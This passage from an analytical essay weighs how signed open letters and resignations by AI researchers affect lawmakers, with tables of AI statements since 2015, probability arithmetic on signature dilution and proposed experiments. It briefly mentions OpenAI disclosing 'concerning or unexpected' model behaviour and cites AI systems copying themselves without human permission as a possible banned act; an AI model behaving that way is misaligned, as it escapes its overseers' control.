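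Many of the acts coincided with other events. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) described lawmakers calling for new rules after Coxon went public, while WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) noted that he did so weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither identifies what caused the lawmakers' response. Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) reported that by 14 September AI chief executives also appeared to agree on the need for regulation, although Congress still had no consensus. Three days later, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, as PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) reported. Anything Congress did after that had at least four plausible causes: Coxon's decision to go public, the break-in,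 the chief executives' apparent support for regulation, and OpenAI's disclosure.

A match between a request and a proposal is also weak evidence of influence. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence asked for a prohibition, and eleven months later Senator Sanders and Representative Casar proposed one. But their summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* does not mention the statement, and their ban is permanent, whereas the statement asked for a conditional one.

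The hardest problem is that the table omits refusals that nobody noticed. Suppose 40 people resign from AI companies over AI's dangers, journalists report on four of them, and officials respond to two. Someone who knows only the reported cases will think that officials respond to half of such resignations, when the true figure is 5 percent. Failed statements are easier to find, because the text and the names usually stay online. The table therefore probably overstates the effect of resignations more than that of statements.

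A warning may also work partly through press coverage. *The Media as a Dual Mediator of the Political Agenda Setting Effect*, a study of six West European countries by Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues, found that media coverage of protests affects which issues members of parliament ask questions about. If the same is true of resignations, a researcher whose departure gets no coverage will have little effect on legislators, however much they gave up.

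### Whether the two kinds work together

Signed statements and resignations may each influence policymakers in a way the other can't. A long list of names makes a view respectable, so a politician can repeat it without seeming eccentric. A resignation gives journalists a person to interview and a specific event to report. On this view, *Pacing the Frontier* and the earlier statements prepared politicians to speak about AI risk, and Coxon then gave them an occasion to do so.

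The events of 2026 fit this account fairly well. Coxon's main claim was about what others in the industry believed, and anyone who doubted it could look up the chief executives who had signed the 2023 statement or the thousand employees who signed in July. Several colleagues then agreed with him under their own names. In Wouters and Walgrave's terms, he supplied commitment, while the earlier signers and his colleagues supplied numbers and unity.

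Sharma resigned before the July statement, which also seems to support the account, but he resigned before the July break-in as well. The extinction statement had been public for almost three years by then, and it should have helped him if a statement by eminent people were enough to prepare officials.

Signed statements and costly refusals do not follow a consistent order in the earlier cases. Hinton left Google after the pause letter but before the extinction statement, which he then signed. In 2024, the departures from OpenAI came before the "Right to Warn" letter, and the strongest formal response in the table followed both. Kokotajlo's refusal and the press reports exposed the problem, and the letter listed demands in response. The evidence better fits the looser idea that the two kinds of act help each other, whichever comes first.

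Even that remains a guess. Wouters and Walgrave found that a protest with all four features impressed politicians more than one with none, but their published estimates simply add the effects together, so they don't show whether commitment counts for more when numbers are already high. A similar experiment could test this on AI warnings by showing legislators a news report in which a scientist either resigns or stays, and in which a thousand colleagues either have or have not signed a statement that agrees with the scientist. If the resignation made a bigger difference when the colleagues had signed, the two kinds of warning would be strengthening each other rather than just adding up.

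## Whether more statements make each one count for less

Open letters about AI used to be occasional, but at least six prominent ones came out between September 2025 and July 2026, two of them four days apart. An official may learn less from the sixth than from the first. This is dilution, in which an audience learns less from each statement as the number of statements grows.

### The record since 2015

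| Date | Statement | Signers | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Letter on robust and beneficial AI | Thousands, including many AI researchers | Research on keeping AI safe and useful |
| July 2015 | Letter on autonomous weapons | Thousands, including many AI researchers | Ban on weapons that attack without meaningful human control |
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | More than 1,000 AI researchers, and others | Adoption of 23 principles |
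| March 2023 | Pause letter | 31,810 | Six-month pause on models beyond GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | More than 500 | Make the risk a global priority |
| February 2024 | Letter on long-view leadership | 2,672 | Action on climate, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI |
| June 2024 | "Right to Warn" letter | 13 | Protection for employees who report risks |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | More than 200 people at launch, later more than 300 | International limits by the end of 2026 |
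| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | 71,390 or 134,015 | Conditional ban on superintelligence |
| February 2026 | "We Will Not Be Divided" | More than 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees | Refuse certain military uses |
| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | A coalition of political and civic groups | AI that serves people instead of replacing them |
| 24 July 2026 | *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* | 25 companies at launch, 235 by 2 August | No premature limits on downloadable models |
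| 28 July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | 1,324 by 2 August | US support for tools to pace AI research |

The signature counts are hard to compare because anyone could sign the pause letter or the Statement on Superintelligence online, whereas *Pacing the Frontier* was for employees of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute helped organise at least six of the thirteen statements, so the list partly reflects how one organisation campaigns.

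### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the Red Lines call at a United Nations meeting on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and on a robust way to enforce those limits.

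Signers did not have to endorse any particular limit. On their website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the organisers give examples of what could be banned, such as letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons or copy themselves without human permission, but they leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. That made the call easier to sign and left governments to do most of the work of setting limits.

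Some of the signatories were unusual for a statement about AI. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, signed, as did Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act. The Chinese AI company Z.ai signed as an organisation. *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories worked mostly for American employers, gave officials no comparable evidence about developers in China.

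The organisers hoped that states would endorse a first set of limits at a summit in India in February 2026, then open treaty negotiations by December. They have since reported holding six workshops in five countries and contacting diplomats from more than twenty. Those meetings reach the second step on the scale of official response. The organisers also cite Pope Francis's support for binding guardrails, but he died five months before the launch. They name no government that has adopted red lines because of the call. With less than four weeks left and President Trump openly opposed to international control of AI, the signers are very unlikely to get their agreement by the deadline.

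### The Statement on Superintelligence

A month after the Red Lines launch, the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and stricter text. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task. They wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it.

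The Future of Life Institute announced that more than 15,000 people had signed on the day of publication. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later put the number above 50,000 and called the signers the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety. The statement's page showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the Future of Life Institute gives 134,015 in its list of open letters. The institute does not explain the difference. Even the larger number is only about 0.04 percent of the US population, so it is a poor measure of public opinion.

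The poll that the institute released with the statement is a better measure. In it, 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, restated the second result as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But that 95 percent would also have included people who were unsure or who wanted only light regulation.

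The breadth of the list is harder to dismiss. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a later posting of the launch announcement, names 25 signers, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Stuart Russell also signed, but he described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", so even a demand this short meant different things to different signers.

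Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar did not cite the statement in their summary of the ban they later proposed.

### Two weeks in July 2026

In July 2026 the heads and employees of AI companies gave Washington five competing proposals in fifteen days.

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that would examine new models before release. He modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. Peers's *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* noted that Sam Altman and Satya Nadella praised the plan.

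The second proposal was a response to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones. Its developer had released it with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. Reports that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models alarmed companies that rely on open weights. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), they asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and argued that openness can make AI safer because more people can find and fix its flaws. None of the 25 companies that signed at launch sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed over the following weekend.

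On 27 July, Dario Amodei published Anthropic's position, which called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The next day, Mark Zuckerberg argued for spreading powerful AI widely, and the employees published *Pacing the Frontier*.

OpenAI supported three of the five. It signed the open-weights letter and endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, and its chief executive had praised Hassabis's plan. These positions are compatible as long as open models are well behind the frontier, since a government could leave weak models alone and restrain the strongest. They conflict once an open model catches up, because nobody can recall weights after release. Kimi K3 had just made that look close, and an official could not tell from OpenAI's signatures which aim the company would give up.

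### How repetition can weaken a statement

Many signers of a new statement may have signed an earlier one. Of the 25 people whom Hardin names, at least seven had signed the Red Lines call a month earlier, including all three AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russell. Anyone who had seen the first list already knew that they were worried. Suppose one signature has raised an observer's estimate that a person is gravely concerned from 0.30 to 0.56. Suppose also that earlier signers sign the next text with probability 0.9 if they are gravely concerned and 0.75 if they are not. The second signature then raises the estimate only to 0.61. Most of the 18 others were not AI experts, so officials could learn more from their signatures about the demand's political appeal than about the danger.

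Signing can also become expected. If 98 percent of concerned people and 80 percent of unconcerned people sign, a signature raises the estimated probability that someone is concerned from 0.30 to only 0.34, while a missing one lowers it to 0.04. Something similar happened to companies with the open-weights letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Anthropic's absence led critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, to accuse it of using safety concerns to protect its business. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight AI. He agreed with much of the letter, but disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The critics had inferred too much from Anthropic's decision not to sign. Employees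 were under less pressure in the same week, since nine in ten people at Anthropic did not sign *Pacing the Frontier*.

Opposing statements can cancel each other out. An official who doubts that AI needs new limits can point to 235 companies, and one who wants limits can point to 1,324 employees. If the two lists seem equally credible, they may not change an official's view of how tightly to control AI, but they still show who disagrees and about what. Axios described competing theories of the danger, in which Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, fear concentrated control and Amodei fears capabilities that spread too fast.

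Finally, readers can run out of attention. This differs from the other three because the statement itself may be as informative as ever. If a congressional aide has an hour a week for AI and five proposals arrive in two weeks, some will go unread, whoever signed them.

### What repetition can add

Later statements have also brought in people whose views were previously unknown or different. Hinton refused to sign the pause letter in 2023, then signed a call for a prohibition in 2025. Amodei did not sign the pause letter either, but he signed *Pacing the Frontier* three years later. An official learns more from the signature of someone who previously refused than from that of someone who signs everything. Axios noticed a broader change of this kind, with company co-founders and chief scientists increasingly leading what had been a campaign of sceptics and academics.

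Differences in wording also help. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement wanted to show how many experts took severe risks seriously. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute issued a statement to show how many people opposed "a rush to superintelligence". Three company heads signed the first statement, but Hardin names none of them among the signers of the second. Readers can compare the two lists to see roughly how far a person is willing to go, which they couldn't tell from either list alone.

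Repeated statements are useful in this way only if they differ in strength. Ten mild statements with the same signers would provide almost no more evidence than one, apart from confirming that nobody had changed their mind.

Repeated warnings can also report what has happened since the last one. The Union of Concerned Scientists published a *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity* about the environment in 1992, with about 1,700 signers. In 2017 the ecologist William Ripple and his colleagues published a "second notice" with more than 15,000 signers, and in 2019 a separate warning of a climate emergency with more than 11,000. The 2017 paper compared the first warning with 25 years of data and found that most of the problems had worsened, with the ozone layer as the main exception, so a reader could learn something from it without caring who had signed. Both later lists were far longer than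 the first, so scientists do not seem to have become less willing to sign, though officials may still have lost interest in the warnings.

### Petitions by economists and messages to officials

Economists have signed petitions on public policy for decades. *Economist Petitions* (Hedengren, Klein and Milton, 2010) covers 35 American petitions from 1994 to 2009, with 10,792 signatures from 6,030 people. At least 44 percent of the signatures therefore came from someone who had already signed another petition in the collection.

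The three researchers classified 15 petitions as increasing liberty, for example by opposing trade protection, and 13 as reducing it, for example by supporting a higher minimum wage. Almost all active signers kept to one side. An official who knew an economist's earlier signatures could usually have predicted which side the next one would be on, and so would have learned little from it. However, the classification reflects the researchers' own idea of liberty, and they counted signatures but did not measure whether any petition influenced policy.

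Frequent signers can still be selective. David Henderson, one of the most active signers, wrote for Econlib that he had turned down a fair number of petitions, sometimes because he found the argument misleading though he agreed with the conclusion. Tyler Cowen, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, said he generally disliked signing because he did not understand the game he was playing. Reasons like these make it risky to treat a missing name as evidence of disagreement.

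The closest evidence on volume comes from emails to state legislators. Software has made ten thousand messages about as easy to organise as one hundred, so the number no longer shows how much effort people put into a cause. Cluverius (2017) surveyed state legislators for *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* and found that volume made no difference to how they responded on prominent issues and made them less responsive on obscure ones. Cluverius thinks they now rely on whether they trust the sender. He told the Public Affairs Council, in *High-Volume Messaging ‘No Longer Works’*, that mass messages "can sound like AstroTurf", meaning a campaign that only pretends to have popular support.

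In Daniel Bergan's field experiment in New Hampshire, by contrast, about three emails per legislator had a large effect. The two results are compatible if legislators notice a few messages about a bill that gets little attention, but don't notice thousands. AI was a prominent issue by September 2026, so Cluverius's findings imply that more signatures would neither help nor hurt much.

Federal agencies also receive mass messages when they invite comments on draft rules. *Lost in the Flood*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, examined 1,049 campaigns of identical or nearly identical comments on 22 rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed from 2012. It compared these with 417 comments from companies and other organisations, which usually contained more technical detail.

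| Treatment by the agency | Mass campaigns | Organisations' comments |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned at least once in its replies | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of mentions | 3 | 14 |
| Average share of requested changes that matched the final rule | 0.26 | 0.42 |

The figures on mentions cover a smaller group of 720 comments. The agency acknowledged most campaigns but engaged with them less. The gap in the last row is less certain, because companies facing regulation wrote most of the organisations' comments and groups that wanted stricter rules ran most of the campaigns. In one of the researchers' three statistical models, the gap could have been due to chance.

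Balla and colleagues did not test whether a tenth campaign counted for less than a first. The campaigns averaged 227 words and rarely included data, and the law requires agencies to address relevant evidence rather than count votes. Senators don't have that duty, so they may give numbers more weight. But the extinction statement and *Pacing the Frontier* are also short and contain no data, so an official who wants evidence would find little to use in either.

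### Whether signing devalues resigning

Statements that are easy to sign might also make people less impressed by acts that require sacrifice. A newspaper reader who has seen "AI could kill everyone" in several signed statements may see a resignation letter containing the same sentence as just another statement. Readers who decide that executives sign warnings to advertise their products may suspect a departing researcher of the same motive.

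More signed statements may also make a resignation count for more. Once signing is common, a signature no longer distinguishes the most worried people from the mildly worried, but a resignation still does. More than 1,300 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier* when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, and nearly all of them appear to have stayed in their jobs. His departure may have been more striking because so many others had only signed.

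The order of events in 2026 counts against the idea that each new statement makes resignations much less credible. Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig resigned in February, before the July proposals, and officials took little notice. Coxon resigned six weeks after those proposals and drew far more reactions from Congress.

This doesn't establish that the statements helped him, given the July break-ins and the approaching election. He had also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so anyone who knew that already had some reason to think he was worried and could learn less from his resignation.

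Trump's response fits the spillover account better. He doubted that an industry's leaders would ever want ruinous regulation, which is a reason to suspect executives who sign warnings but hardly applies to Coxon. Yet he dismissed the fears as a whole. Spillover may therefore be strongest among people who already distrust the companies.

### Whether resignations can lose value too

Resignations are harder to repeat than signatures. Hinton can sign a new statement every month, but he could leave Google only once, so each resignation usually adds a person whose willingness to leave was previously unknown. Thirty researchers leaving one company over safety would also be better evidence of widespread alarm there than three.

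Each of the thirty might still be weaker evidence of the individual's concern. Coxon's fame has given people who left later a model to copy, and Anthropic's stock-market listing has made it easier for many employees to live without a salary. If friends and donors also came to expect worried researchers to quit, some people would leave to keep their approval. Observers would then think worse of those who stayed, whatever their reasons for staying.

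Journalists would probably lose interest in resignations before the resignations lost their value as evidence. A tenth resignation is barely news unless the person is famous or reveals something. Researchers who leave later may therefore need to offer checkable facts to get coverage, as Daniel Kokotajlo could with OpenAI's exit contract.

### How to measure dilution

A researcher could start by comparing the names on *Pacing the Frontier* with those on earlier lists to count repeat signers. This would take little work, but it would leave out the anonymous signers.

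A better method would be to survey employees anonymously after each statement, asking how worried they are and whether they signed. Suppose a signature on the first statement had a likelihood ratio of 3. If 70 percent of the gravely concerned and 50 percent of the rest signed the next statement, the ratio would have fallen to 1.4, so a signature would have been diluted as evidence of grave concern. Companies would have to allow these surveys, and employees would have to trust that they were anonymous.

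Neither method would show how officials react. A researcher could count how often legislative records mention each statement in the month after its release, and check whether the count is lower when several other statements have just appeared. But thirteen statements in eleven years are too few to separate fatigue from the effects of incidents and elections.

An experiment could test whether earlier statements make a new statement or a resignation count for less. Congressional staff would read either one earlier statement or five, then read about a scientist who either signs a new statement or resigns, and rate how seriously they took the warning. If reading five statements instead of one lowered the ratings for signing but not for resigning, the extra statements would not be making resignations count for less. To reliably detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the effect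 on signing and the effect on resigning, a researcher would need about 350 people in each of the four groups, or 1,400 in all. Wouters and Walgrave managed to recruit 269 politicians. Members of the public would be much easier to find, but few of them read open letters for work, so they might show no fatigue even if officials do.
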